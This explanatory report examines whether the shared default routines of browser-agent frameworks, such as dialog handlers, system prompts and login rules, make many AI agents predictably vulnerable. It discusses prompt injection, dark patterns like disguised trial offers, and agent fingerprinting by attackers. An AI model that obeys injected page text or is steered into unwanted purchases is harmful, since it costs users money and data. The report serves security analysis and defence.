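# Shared routines in AI agent frameworks as predictable targets for attackers

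## What are an agent's shared routines, and why might they matter to an attacker?

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to carry out a task in repeated steps. A browser agent works mostly on websites. A user types a request in ordinary language, and the agent opens pages, reads, clicks and types until it has a result or reaches its step limit. Developers can write all the software around the model themselves or start from an agent framework, which is reusable software that links a model to a browser and runs the loop of observing the page, deciding what to do and acting. LangChain, a company that makes such software, uses "framework" for one layer of it and "harness" for a higher layer that adds default prompts and ready-made handling of tools. Other writers use the two words loosely, and this report uses "framework" for both layers.

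Websites often interrupt visitors in similar ways, such as with pop-ups, so agent frameworks include shared routines for handling them. A shared routine is ready-made code or a standing instruction for a recurring situation. Every agent built on the framework inherits these routines unless its developer changes them. This saves developers a lot of work, but an attacker who knows how one agent responds to a pop-up may also know how many others respond.

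### One errand through the loop

In *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents*, Ukani, Haddadi and colleagues (2025) asked agents to visit a page that lists shoes and find the cheapest price. The page links to separate pages for sneakers and dress shoes, so the agent has to open both and compare prices. The task doesn't require a purchase, an account or any personal information.

The framework, which is the software around the model, describes the current page to the model, receives its choice of action, carries out that action, and then either stops or repeats the process. Ersoy, Lee and colleagues (2026) call this the observe-plan-act cycle in *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents*. To observe, an agent may take a screenshot, read the page's HTML, or use the accessibility tree, a shortened version of the page that browsers produce for people who rely on assistive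 technology. To plan, the framework combines that material with the user's goal and some instructions into a prompt for the model. To act, it passes the model's answer to an automation library such as Playwright, which performs the click or keystroke.

*AgentTell* (Shahriar, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) describes one step in version 0.13.1 of Browser Use, a well-known open-source framework. The model receives the user's request, a history of earlier steps, the agent's plan, a numbered list of the page elements it can click or fill in, a step count and a screenshot. It replies with a one-sentence verdict on its last action, a note to keep, a next goal and one or more actions. The history includes these notes at every later step, so the model still has the price of the sneakers after the agent has seen the dress shoes.

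The model does not operate the browser directly. Software carries out its actions on the page and sends information about the page back to it. *WebFovea* (2026), a paper on agents that work from screenshots, describes each step as a round trip that can go wrong at four points: the software may misread the model's reply, perform a different action from the intended one, report the outcome wrongly, or fail to show the model what it needs to see. The software can also respond to an event on the page before the model receives any description of it.

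Suppose now that the shoe shop, like real shops, covers the list with a consent banner, a notice asking the visitor to accept or refuse cookies and tracking. Such banners intercept clicks on the page, as Crawlee's *Dismissing cookie modals*, a guide for a web-crawling library, explains, so a click meant for the sneakers doesn't reach them. Some sites also withhold all their content until the visitor answers.

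The agent then meets a pop-up. In an example from Ersoy and colleagues, a shopping site offers a 30-day free trial of a premium membership, with a prominent blue button to continue and a small "x" to close. The trial eventually turns into a charge on the customer's card. This kind of pop-up is part of the page, so it can appear in the model's list of things to click. A JavaScript dialog, by contrast, is a message box from the browser itself that halts the page until somebody answers it. In the tools that Playwright's *Dialogs* documents, no other browser action can run while a dialog is open.

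The dress-shoe page may require a login before it shows a price. Ukani and colleagues built a milder version, a page that hid the price until the visitor entered an email address. The page may also fail to load, leaving a blank screen, an error, or a browser warning about an untrusted security certificate. The agent then has to wait, reload, go back, look elsewhere, click through the warning, or give up.

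The user's request doesn't cover any of this. Someone looking for the lowest price on shoes hasn't said anything about tracking, trial memberships, email addresses or certificates, and some of these choices matter more than others. The agent has to base its response on something other than the request.

### Where the response comes from

A handler is a shared routine written as code that runs when a particular event occurs, often without calling the model. Browser Use, for instance, included a handler in its earlier 0.x versions that accepted JavaScript dialogs as soon as they opened, so that the browser did not hang. Code can also handle consent banners. For work across many sites, Crawlee's guide recommends a rule set from the search company DuckDuckGo that covers more than 300 consent systems and clicks through the banner to refuse consent. It does nothing on a page that matches none of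 its rules. Code can also do most of a task. Browser Use lets a developer save a successful run and replay its clicks and typing later without calling the model at each step. The replay stops with an error at the first step it cannot match to the page.

The system prompt is the standing instructions that the model receives before the user's task. Browser Use supplies its own by default, even when a developer switches to another model, but the developer can extend or replace it. According to *Building Browser Agents* (2025), a system prompt defines, among other things, the agent's patterns of behaviour and how it recovers from failure. An older Browser Use prompt, in a copy on the website Glama, has instructions on avoiding unnecessary logins, waiting for slow pages and refreshing when expected elements are missing, all of which would be relevant to the shoe errand.

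Some of these instructions specify more of the agent's behavior than others. The text-based agent in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) receives a page description that marks any dialog blocking the page, along with the instruction to "handle these first". This specifies when to deal with the dialog, but not which button to press. The prompt for ChatGPT Operator, an early OpenAI browser agent, was more specific about when to ask for confirmation. Willison's *ChatGPT Operator system prompt* reproduces a rule that the agent must ask the user for final confirmation before the last step of any task with outside effects, such as submitting a purchase, but not before an intermediate step such as putting an item in a cart.

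When neither the code nor the prompt covers a situation, the agent's response comes from habits the model learned in training. For example, the browser prompt in *Architecture Matters for Multi-Agent Security* (2026) only explains how to refer to elements on the page, lists the available actions, and tells the model to take the best action towards the user's goal. It has no safety instructions, so any caution the agent shows comes from the model's training. The agent would also respond to a consent banner in whatever way training had made likely, even if nobody had planned for that case.

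A trained habit is not strictly a shared routine, because the framework does not contain it, but it can still make agents behave alike. Trained habits may also be replacing handlers, a shift that Gregor Zunic, a co-founder of Browser Use, has argued for. His post *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Frameworks* describes an agent as just a loop of tool calls and places all the value in the trained model rather than in the code around it. A later post, *The Bitter Lesson of Agent Harnesses*, also objects to ready-made helpers for clicking and scrolling, which he regards as constraints that the model has to work against. The framework has changed in line with his argument, and in *browser-use 1.0.8* (2026), released on 22 November, the model writes Python code that controls Chrome directly. A handler from the 0.x versions may therefore be a poor guide to what the current version does, so a description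 of any framework's behaviour needs a version number.

### Rules and tendencies

Code produces a given response more reliably than written instructions to a model do. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, a developer can attach a "hook", a command that runs at a set point in the agent's work. Anthropic recommends hooks for actions that should happen every time, whatever the model would have chosen. Anthropic's *Steering Claude Code* (2026) says the model will follow written instructions "most of the time", but may fail to in a long session, in an ambiguous situation, or when hostile text in a file interferes. The same contrast applies to shopping agents. Crawlee's guide says that asking a model to dismiss a consent banner "fails less predictably than a rule set", because the outcome depends on how the model reads the page.

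Handlers are nearly, but not fully, deterministic. The code has to recognise the event, and a rule written for one company's banner will miss another's. Some of Claude Code's hooks always fire but then leave the decision to a model. Nous Research's Hermes agent has a setting that controls whether the model gets a chance to answer JavaScript dialogs. By default, the software holds each dialog until the model answers, and dismisses it if there is no answer after 300 seconds. The alternatives dismiss or accept every dialog immediately. The presence of a dialog handler therefore doesn't show whether the model had a say.

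An attacker can work out in advance how an open-source handler will respond by reading its code, without running an agent. Reading is less informative for a system prompt or a trained habit, so the attacker also has to run the agent many times and count its responses. That is harder, but the tendency can still be useful because the total across many agents is fairly predictable even when each agent's response is not. Suppose a model accepts a certain kind of offer in 30 trials out of 100. The attacker couldn't tell whether the next agent would accept, but could expect about 3,000 acceptances from 10,000 independent visits.

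The source of a response also determines which agents share it. A handler comes with a framework, and often only with certain versions and settings of it. A system prompt also comes with the framework, but different models may follow it differently. A trained habit comes with the model, in every framework that uses that model. If several agents in an experiment press the same button, the cause might be the framework, the model or both, and separating them requires varying one while holding the other fixed. Shahriar and colleagues did this when they ran six models on the same unaltered default prompt, although they were studying leaks of private information between websites. Unrelated frameworks can also become similar without sharing any code. The United Nations University (UNU) reports that agent systems are converging on similar designs, including limits on repetition and hooks at fixed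 points, because their developers ran into the same practical failures.

### From a shared response to a shared weakness

In a prompt injection, an agent treats text in the material it reads as an instruction. This can happen because the user's request and the words on a web page both reach the model as text through the same channel, and the model may fail to tell them apart. A successful injection diverts the agent from its task to the attacker's.

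A dark pattern is an interface design that steers people into choices they would not otherwise make. Ersoy and colleagues adopt a classification with five broad families:

- obstruction, which makes an action harder than it needs to be
- sneaking, which hides or delays information that the user would have objected to
- interface interference, which favours some options over others through the layout
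- forced action, which demands an extra step before the user can continue
- social engineering, which presents options or information so as to make a particular action more likely

The blue button and the tiny "x" on the trial offer are examples of interface interference, and a price that appears only after the visitor gives an email address looks like forced action. Neither contains a command to the agent. A dark pattern can work while the agent is doing its task normally, getting past an obstacle to see a price.

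Shared routines affect these two kinds of deception differently. A handler that never passes the page's text to a model can't be influenced by injected instructions, but suspicious wording can't change what it does either. Sending the decision to the model lets the agent respond to suspicious wording, but also exposes it to injection.

Either sort of deception could fool a single agent that had no shared routine at all. The worry peculiar to shared routines concerns scale, and it rests on a chain of four claims:

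1. Many agents share the same routines.
2. The shared routines make those agents behave uniformly.
3. Somebody who controls a web page can turn the uniform behaviour against the user.
4. One deception therefore reaches many agents.

Each link needs its own evidence, and it is easy to mistake evidence for one link for evidence for the next. Source code and documentation can show what a framework does by default, but not how many people run it unaltered. Browser Use, for example, lets developers replace its prompt and advises them to stay on one exact version until they choose to upgrade, so agents built on the same framework may differ considerably.

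Repeated trials are needed to show that agents behave uniformly. A shared system prompt does not prove it, because models follow prompts only most of the time, and trials on one model may reflect a tendency of that model instead of an effect of the framework. Uniform behaviour can also be harmless, as when ten thousand agents close a newsletter pop-up in the same way. Showing harm requires cases in which the usual response makes the user lose something, such as money, a password or control over personal data, and no later safeguard (a confirmation before payment, for example) prevents the loss.

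Even if the other three claims hold, the conclusion about scale does not necessarily follow. A deception that works on a test page has to keep working across different sites, errands, models and versions, and the agents have to visit the page in the first place. An attacker who wanted to deceive agents while showing human visitors an ordinary page would also need to tell them apart. This would be easier if agents had a recognisable fingerprint, a set of technical or behavioural traits that identifies the kind of visitor. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) studies whether they do, to help website owners manage automated traffic, but attackers could use the same ability. If the uniformity turns out to come from a few widely used models, the argument as stated would fail, but one deception might still reach many agents, and rewriting the frameworks' handlers would do little to stop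 it.

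## What do published frameworks do by default, and how widely are the defaults shared?

JavaScript dialogs are a good place to compare defaults, because they halt the page and every framework therefore has to do something about them.

The dialogs come in four common types. An alert shows a message and an "OK" button. A confirm offers "OK" and "Cancel", and a prompt asks for text. A beforeunload dialog warns people about to leave a page that they may lose unsaved work. Software can accept a dialog, which means pressing "OK" or leaving the page, or dismiss it, which means pressing "Cancel" or staying. The choice makes no difference for an alert, but for a confirm it determines how the question is answered.

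### Defaults for JavaScript dialogs

The Playwright library dismisses dialogs automatically so that developers "don't have to handle them", according to its documentation. If a developer registers a dialog handler, Playwright no longer does this, and the handler must accept or dismiss each dialog or the action that opened it will stall.

Playwright's server for agents instead gives the agent the dialog's type and text and requires it to answer. The agent must explicitly choose to accept or dismiss the dialog, so there is no default answer. In one of Playwright's examples, a confirm dialog asks whether the user is sure about deleting something, and the agent can send either reply. Playwright therefore has a default answer for scripts, which can't read the message, but not for agents.

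Browser Use's older handler accepted dialogs to keep the browser from hanging, the reverse of what the Playwright library does. In at least one 0.x version, it accepted every type of dialog, including confirms. According to a comment in the code, the browser will crash five seconds later unless the code reactivates the tab, so the programmers were evidently trying to solve a technical problem. The code logged the first 50 characters of the dialog's message but accepted the dialog regardless of what the message said.

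That handler may no longer exist. The last 0.x release came out on 26 October 2026, and a rewritten version 1.0 followed on 10 November. Zunic's package page for version 1.0.8 lists defaults for the model and the browser, among other things, but none for JavaScript dialogs. The new version runs on Browser Use's *browser-harness*, an engine whose standing instructions direct the model to short guides, including one on dialogs, when it gets stuck. This suggests that the model now makes more of these decisions itself, but these sources don't show what happens if the model does nothing.

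agent-browser, a command-line tool from Vercel Labs that gives agents a browser, distinguishes between the types. It accepts alerts and beforeunload warnings automatically, and leaves confirms and prompts open until the agent answers. The developer ctate, in *Add auto-dismissal for alert and beforeunload dialogs*, explained that the tool used to hang when a site opened a dialog. (Despite the title, the code accepts these dialogs.) Alerts and beforeunload warnings rarely call for a decision, in ctate's view, whereas confirms and prompts need an explicit command so that agents make "deliberate choices for destructive actions". Developers can also switch the automatic rule off.

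The number of this change places it after version 0.20.0 of March 2026, in which the project stopped building on Playwright (agent-browser, 2026). The project may have lost Playwright's automatic dismissal as a result and then needed its own rule, although ctate doesn't mention this. The tool had reached version 0.42.0 by 10 November, according to Releasebot's *agent-browser Updates & Release Notes* (2026), so the rule may have changed again.

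Hermes leaves more to the model than agent-browser does, holding each dialog for up to 300 seconds while the model decides. Nous Research's *Browser CDP Supervisor* explains that without this arrangement, an agent can't tell that a dialog is open, and its next actions hang or return obscure errors. The time limit stops a faulty agent from stalling forever. Nous Research suggests switching to automatic acceptance for beforeunload warnings when the agent just needs to move on.

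| Software | Alerts | Confirms and prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Playwright library | Dismisses | Dismisses |
| Playwright's server for agents | Model answers | Model answers |
| Browser Use, at least one 0.x version | Accepts | Accepts |
| agent-browser, spring 2026 | Accepts | Model answers |
| Hermes | Model answers, with dismissal after 300 seconds | Model answers, with dismissal after 300 seconds |

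Defaults matter most for confirm dialogs because these offer a real choice, but projects set them differently. An agent might press "OK", press "Cancel" or pause for the model to decide, depending on the software its developer picked. Knowing that a visitor is an AI agent is therefore not enough to predict its response.

A default can also come from software beneath the framework. Browserbase rents out cloud browsers that agents built on quite different frameworks can use. Nous Research reports that Browserbase's connection software uses Playwright internally and dismisses dialogs within about 10 milliseconds, before Hermes has time to respond. Hermes therefore replaces the page's dialog functions with its own, so that the model can still choose a response. Browserbase also recommends replacing those functions, but it warns that scripts will otherwise hang until somebody dismisses the dialog.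 This seems to conflict with Nous Research's report, though the two companies may have different setups in mind. If Nous Research is right, the company that hosts an agent's browser may supply a dialog routine even if the agent's developer never thought about dialogs.

### Logins, CAPTCHAs and getting stuck

System prompts cover situations that are harder to handle with a single button press. Under Browser Use's older prompt, the agent should log in only if necessary and only if it has credentials. If it meets a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to tell people from bots, it should try to solve it, and otherwise go back or try another site. If it gets stuck on an open-ended task, it should reconsider the task and look for another way through, because a login box sometimes appears on a page that is still partly accessible. The agent should also check whether it keeps repeating an action without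 making progress.

These rules leave many decisions to the model. An agent with the user's password must still determine whether a task requires a login, and two models could reasonably reach different conclusions.

In another public prompt file, for an agent that also selects page elements by number, the only instruction on pop-ups and cookies is to handle them by "accepting or closing them". It doesn't mention refusing cookies or specify when to close a banner rather than accept it, so a model could do either and still follow the instruction.

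Browser Use's newer instructions are stricter about logins. An agent using its browser-harness should stop at a login page and ask the user. The exception is single sign-on, where one account opens many sites. If Chrome is already signed in, the agent may use that account without asking, but it must still stop for passwords, extra security codes, consent screens and any doubt about which account to use. These instructions are for coding agents such as Claude Code that use the engine directly, so the 1.0 Python library may not follow the same rule. In that library, a developer can give the model a password through a special function and restrict the password to one domain. The library hides the password from the output, but Zunic warns that Python code written by the model can still read it.

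The effect of a login rule also depends on whether the agent starts out logged in. By default, Hermes creates a fresh browser profile for each session and discards it afterwards. Nous Research's *Browser Automation* describes the agent as "logged into nothing". Users can instead give it a copy of their real profile. browser-harness normally attaches to the Chrome that the user already has open, with all its logins, so an instruction to stop at login pages will apply much less often.

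Browser Use has largely shifted CAPTCHA handling from the model to its cloud service. The default browser in version 1.0 runs on the company's cloud, which tries to solve CAPTCHAs automatically while the agent waits. In the 0.x documentation, developers had to turn the cloud browser on. Browser Use's *Changelog* records that automated runs on an earlier version of its cloud agent used to give up too early while the solver was working, and now wait.

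This makes the CAPTCHA routine more widely shared than a line in a prompt. A developer who stays on version 1.0.8 keeps the same Python code, but the company runs the solver and can presumably change it for all its cloud users at once. Developers can switch the solver off or use a local browser, and Zunic adds that no setup can solve every CAPTCHA.

### The inheritance from software testing

Much browser automation began as a way to test websites. A typical test script opens a company's own site, clicks through a task such as a purchase, and checks that the right page appears. The tester knows the site and usually works with made-up data. If the software presses the wrong button, the test fails and somebody looks into it, so answering every dialog the same way does little harm.

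Advice for testers often assumes they have this control over the page. For pop-ups that appear at unpredictable moments in a test, Datadog, which sells monitoring and testing software, suggests asking the third party that provides the pop-up for a rule to keep it from appearing, such as a special cookie. QA.tech, which makes an AI testing agent, lists ways for developers to replace browser dialogs with elements of the page itself, partly because dialogs interrupt tests. Neither suggestion helps an agent comparing prices on a website its operator doesn't control.

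Grafana likewise advises users of its k6 testing tool to make their site's cookie banner appear early in the test, then close or accept it before continuing. The tester needn't worry about the privacy effects of accepting, because the only visitor is a test script. Another testing company, mabl, automatically dismisses all browser dialogs except the browser's own password boxes. In cloud runs, it also clears unexpected pop-ups on the page that block an element the test needs.

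An agent visits pages that nobody has vetted, sometimes while logged in to the user's real accounts. Chrome for Developers' *History of JavaScript dialogs* says the Chromium team discourages JavaScript dialogs partly because they are commonly used to harm users. Browser Use's *browser-harness 0.1.14* (2026) recommends Playwright for repeatable tests of "your own app" in a clean browser, and its own tool for work in the user's logged-in Chrome.

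Projects differ in how much of the testing tools' approach they have kept. The link is clearest where the code is the same, as in Nous Research's account of Browserbase or in agent-browser before March 2026. It is weaker for Browser Use, whose old handler accepted dialogs that Playwright would have dismissed, though it shared the testing tools' priority of keeping the browser from stalling. Agent-browser, Hermes and Playwright's own server for agents have all moved away from answering confirm dialogs automatically, so the testing tools' defaults are not a general rule for agents.

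### How many agents share a default?

Browser Use is popular, but it is hard to tell how many people use it. Radhakishan (2026), in *Give your coding agent browser control*, a page on a personal website, reported that it had more than 108,000 GitHub stars on 6 August 2026. browser-harness had about 17,300 in an undated registry listing. However, people can star a project without ever installing it, and servers that reinstall a package for every automated test inflate download counts. Counting mentions of the name is also unreliable, because OpenAI's Codex has a feature labelled "Browser use" that is unrelated to the company.

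Performance also gives developers little reason to settle on one tool. In October 2026, Browser Use ran the same OpenAI model on 100 tasks with four different browser tools, using the same kind of cloud browser for each. Playwright's server, Google's Chrome DevTools server, agent-browser and Browser Use's own tool all scored between 56 and 61 out of 100. None of the other three tools' scores differed from Browser Use's by a statistically reliable amount. The company has an interest in the result, but a win for its own tool would have helped it more than a tie.

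Products that contain a framework's code are better evidence of sharing than stars. Every installation of Hermes includes browser-harness, according to Nous Research, and version 1.0.8 of Browser Use requires one exact version of the same engine. So two well-known projects send their clicks through the same code, but they don't necessarily share a response to dialogs, because Hermes adds its own software for those. Counting the products built on browser-harness would therefore show how far the engine has spread, but would overestimate how many agents share any particular routine.

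Products can also drop a framework. Agent Zero, an open-source agent project, used to include a browsing agent built on Browser Use. According to the release notes in *github agent0ai/agent-zero v1.10*, its developers have removed both that agent and the browser-use package from the core. People who still want the agent will have to install a community plugin.

Forks, which are separate copies of a project that other people maintain, also spread defaults. chrome-use is a fork of agent-browser and carries ctate's dialog rule. Its maintainer, leeguooooo, adopts changes from the original project selectively. *Commit Graph* (2026) describes copying a change to screenshots but leaving out the parts that didn't suit the fork. The maintainers of one browser-harness fork always copy the core files from the original word for word, and if a new version causes problems, they go back to an older one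 instead of editing it. A default is much more likely to survive unchanged in that fork than in chrome-use.

Prompt text is copied even more easily than code. A forum post titled *browser-use提示词* ("browser-use prompt") reproduces the older instructions on logins and getting stuck word for word. The post shows that the text has circulated, but not that anybody runs an agent on it. Another project's code is stronger evidence because it imports Browser Use's prompt and replaces the rules for formatting the model's replies with its own. Agents built on that project share some, but not all, of their instructions with Browser Use.

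We don't know how many developers keep the defaults, but many probably do. Browser Use's introductory examples don't set a system prompt, and the 0.x documentation says developers don't need one. Changing a default takes effort, and a developer whose agent works has little reason to look for the setting.

The versions in use may vary a lot, however. Zunic's package page lists nine releases of Browser Use between 10 and 22 November 2026, not counting test versions, and some developers are probably still using 0.x. Within a single version there is little variation. Version 1.0.8, for example, fixes the exact version of every package it depends on.

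Browser Use collects anonymous usage statistics unless the user turns them off. These include the model, the number of steps and the sites visited, and could show how many runs use the default model. Zunic's list of the data collected doesn't include whether a developer has replaced the system prompt, so even the company may not be able to tell from these data how widely its prompt is used.

The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at MIT, lists "None found" for technical guardrails, safety evaluations and outside testing on its *Browser Use* page. It adds that the developers appear to recommend, but not require, a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage an agent can do. A search that found no safeguards doesn't prove that the software has none. Version 1.0.8, like 0.x, lets developers restrict an agent to certain domains. By default it also asks the model to review each run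 afterwards and report any prompt injection it notices, but by then the agent has already acted.

Outsiders often can't see the defaults of commercial agents because much of the code and many of the prompts are private. The Operator prompt became public in January 2025 because the security researcher Johann Rehberger got hold of a copy, and Willison thought it was better documentation than anything official. Companies do describe some of their agents' behavior. According to Browser Use, ChatGPT's browser asks the user before visiting each new website, and Claude in Chrome asks for permission by site or by action. Users can relax these checks, for example by allowing ChatGPT to visit all sites. These descriptions cover permissions but not how the agent handles a dialog or cookie banner once it reaches a site.

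This gap in the evidence is serious because a commercial agent could be the clearest case of a shared default. A company that runs its own agent can give every customer the same prompt and code, whereas thousands of developers using an open-source framework can each change the prompt or delay an upgrade.

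## What does experience with identical software predict?

Worries about identical software are much older than AI agents. Security researchers use the word "monoculture" for a population of systems that run the same software and so share its weaknesses. The term comes from farming, where a single disease can destroy a field planted with one variety of crop. Researchers have disagreed since the 1990s about how far the comparison holds for computers, and much of that argument also applies to agents.

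### The original argument

In *Building Diverse Computer Systems*, Forrest, Somayaji and Ackley (1997) noted that identical machines behave consistently, run the same applications, and are easier to debug and maintain. But anyone who finds a way into one machine can also get into every other machine with the same configuration. If attackers had to tailor each attack to a particular machine, each attack would take so much more work that only sites with valuable information would be worth attacking. The Morris worm, which spread itself across the internet in 1988, gave some early evidence for this, because it could infect only a few types of machine.

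Forrest and colleagues wanted copies of the same program to differ in details that no user relies on, such as how the program arranges data in memory, rather than have people run different programs. As a demonstration, they altered a compiler, the software that turns source code into a runnable program, to vary the memory layout of the programs it produced. This disrupted a known attack on a Linux printing program and hardly slowed the programs they tested.

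They also acknowledged that many security holes lie "within the box", meaning that the program is doing what its code specifies, and that rearranging its memory won't close them. This limit is important for agents. Browser Use's developers wrote its old handler to accept every confirm dialog, so every copy would have done so regardless of its memory layout.

In *CyberInsecurity* (2003), Dan Geer and six other security experts applied the monoculture argument to Microsoft. Most of the world's computers ran Microsoft's operating systems, so the same viruses and worms threatened most of them at once. *CyberInsecurity* called for governments to encourage a wider mix of systems. It was published by a trade association whose members included Microsoft's competitors, though its reasoning can be judged separately. In *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, Geer (2003) added that farmers have to keep putting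 more energy and fertilizer into a monoculture to sustain it. Dave Aucsmith of Microsoft replied in the same magazine that monocultures are hard to find in practice. Agent frameworks vary in their versions and settings, which gives some reason to doubt that agents form a monoculture either.

### Five frameworks instead of one

The danger in a monoculture is correlated failure, in which many systems fail together from one cause. A simplified example shows how diversity affects this risk. Suppose each agent framework has a 10% chance of containing a serious flaw, and such a flaw exposes every agent built on that framework.

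If all agents use one framework, there is a 10% chance that all of them are exposed and a 90% chance that none are. If they are divided equally among five frameworks whose flaws are independent, all agents are exposed only if all five frameworks have a flaw, which has a probability of 0.1⁵, or 0.001%. The chance that none of the five has a flaw is 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so there is about a 41% chance that at least some agents are exposed.

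The expected share of exposed agents is 10% in both cases. Each of the five frameworks has a 10% chance of exposing its fifth of the agents, so each adds 2 percentage points to the average, for a total of 10%. Diversity leaves the average unchanged here, but it makes total failure very unlikely and partial failure much more likely.

Whether five frameworks are safer than one depends on the kind of harm. If each exposed agent costs its own user $50 and harms nobody else, the expected loss is the same. Five frameworks are safer if total failure does extra damage, for example because a bank can reverse a few thousand fraudulent purchases but not a few million. They are more dangerous if a single exposed agent can cause the full damage, because the chance of that damage would be 41% instead of 10%. This could happen if, for example, the agent holds a password to a system that all the others depend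 on.

These figures depend heavily on the frameworks being independent. Suppose all five include the same component, which has a 5% chance of a serious flaw. The rest of each framework's code must then have a risk of about 5.3% to keep the framework's total risk at 10%. A flaw in the shared component exposes every agent, so the chance of total exposure is about 5%, 5,000 times as high as with independent frameworks.

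| Arrangement | Chance that some agents are exposed | Chance that all are exposed | Expected share exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One framework | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Five independent frameworks | 41% | 0.001% | 10% |
| Five frameworks with a shared component | 27.5% | 5% | 10% |

If the frameworks shared a component with just a 1% chance of a flaw, the chance that all of them would be exposed would rise to about 1%, a thousand times the figure for independent frameworks. The number of frameworks in use can therefore overstate their diversity. Browser Use and Hermes, for example, both include browser-harness.

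Bradner (2004) gave a similar example, in which an organisation used operating systems from ten vendors "who did not share their code", so a flaw in one system would put only about 10% of the organisation at risk. Bradner nevertheless called the talk of monocultures "accurate but irrelevant", because it would be nearly impossible to find more than three suitable systems. Bruce Schneier, who had co-written *CyberInsecurity*, raised a related objection in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010). He wrote that South American potatoes come in hundreds of varieties, whereas a company might manage two operating systems, and "two is little better than one". That seems too strong for the example above, where two independent frameworks would cut the chance of total exposure from 10% to 1%, although any one flaw would still expose half of all agents.

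The fixed 10% is the least realistic part of the example. A flaw in a framework that everybody uses is worth more to an attacker than a flaw in one of five frameworks, so attackers would probably search the shared framework harder. Defenders would probably do the same, and it isn't obvious which effect is larger.

### Which attacks diversity stops

In 2007, the US Air Force was planning to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers, and it asked a workshop of experts about the security risks. Ken Birman and Fred Schneider (2008), in *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software*, reported the findings. They divided attacks into three classes:

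- configuration attacks, which exploit the way someone has set up a system
- technology attacks, which exploit errors in the design or programming of the software
- trust attacks, which exploit one machine's trust in another

A monoculture helps against configuration attacks, because experts can prepare one setup carefully and use it everywhere. Birman and Schneider thought these were probably the most common attacks at the time. A monoculture is especially vulnerable to technology attacks, but randomising each copy's memory layout, as Forrest and colleagues had proposed, can stop some of them. This protection works only some of the time, and it often turns a break-in into a crash, which is little help if the system has to keep running.

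Diversity makes attacks that exploit trust between machines easier. If different machines on a network trust each other, an attacker can choose the weakest one and use it to reach the rest. Five frameworks are therefore more dangerous than one when the systems running them trust each other.

Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, concluded that the conventional view of monocultures "oversimplifies and misleads", and that a monoculture with automated diversity is a sensible defence. Their conclusion is less reassuring for agents than for desktop computers. A default that accepts every dialog resembles a bad configuration, which experts could correct once for everyone. But a misleading web page exploits what an agent takes the page to mean, and automated diversity, such as rearranging the agent's memory, doesn't change that. The workshop report makes a similar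 point about web standards, which Schneider and Birman also regard as monocultures. If an attack exploits the meaning of a standard interface, randomising the software behind the interface doesn't stop it.

Agents would be diverse in the relevant sense only if they responded differently to the same page, as the frameworks do with confirm dialogs. Users would notice those differences, whereas Forrest and colleagues looked for variations that users would never see.

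### Decisions that go wrong together

Shared software can also do harm without an attacker. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan, 2021) models two firms that each want to hire the best candidate. A firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluators or with an algorithm available to both firms. All the rankings contain errors. The two firms' human evaluators make independent errors, but the algorithm gives both firms the same ranking. The firms hire in a random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

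Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under certain conditions, two firms will both choose an algorithm that is more accurate than their own evaluators and yet end up with worse hires in total. Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever the other does. But when both use it, the firm that hires second just takes the next name on the same list, while its own evaluators might have spotted a good candidate whom the algorithm had underrated.

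Agent developers could fall into a similar trap. Each has good reason to pick the framework or model that works best for its own users, and little reason to consider that this makes agents more alike. But the theorem doesn't show that this happens, because it is about firms that compete for the same candidates, and people who use agents to compare shoe prices mostly don't compete with each other.

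Rishi Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, studied whether shared components cause several systems to fail the same people. They divided how often all the systems failed a person by how often this would happen if the systems failed independently. In the example of five frameworks with a shared component, this ratio is 5,000. Sharing training data reliably made the failures coincide more. Sharing a foundation model, a large model that developers adapt for many purposes, had mixed effects, depending on how developers adapted it. A shared component is therefore a reason to look for correlated failure, but it doesn't establish how much there is.

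Lewis Hammond and colleagues extended this concern to agents in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025). Leading models are so expensive to train that a small number of them underlie many agents, which may then share vulnerabilities and fail together. Hammond and colleagues describe a risk, and only experiments can show how alike agents really are. They also place the common weakness mainly in the model, so agents on unrelated frameworks could share it.

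### The case for sharing, and the PHP flaws

Schneier argued that one operating system "locked down by experts" is far more secure than two configured by less expert administrators. More people have a reason to examine widely shared code, and when somebody finds a flaw, one fix can protect every user. Identical copies can also help protect each other. In *Application Communities*, Locasto, Sidiroglou and Keromytis proposed that independent copies of a program monitor themselves for attacks and warn the others when they detect one.

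The PHP flaws of October 2026 tested these claims on a very large scale. PHP is a programming language that runs some 70% of websites, according to *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026). On 21 October, the project released emergency fixes for two critical flaws, together called PHP2Shell, that could let an attacker run code on a server without logging in.

The flaws had been in PHP for more than a decade, so its popularity hadn't led to their early discovery. The PHP Foundation explains in *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) that a developer noticed the first signs of one of them in 2024, while fixing a problem from PHP's first external audit in years. Nobody knew a practical way to exploit it, and work on a fix repeatedly stalled. On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif and OpenAI independently reported the same underlying problem,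 and another security firm, Wiz, reported it on 24 August.

The flaws were also harder to fix because so many people depended on PHP. The faulty code handled memory and errors for nearly every request. The security team worried that a change would break compatibility, create new ways to crash servers, or force changes on many third-party extensions. The PHP Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure" and blames the team's need for consensus and its lack of resources.

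The project had arranged for the biggest web hosts to get the fixes before the public did. On 20 October, two days before the planned release, the flaws' identification numbers began to circulate online. The project then brought the release forward, according to EconoTimes' *PHP Moves Security Fixes Forward After Vulnerability IDs Leak* (2026). Whittaker judged that the secrecy had still largely held. But at least one attacker seems to have had a head start. Arghire reported in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) that the first exploitation attempts date from 17 October. Mass activity began soon after the fixes came out.

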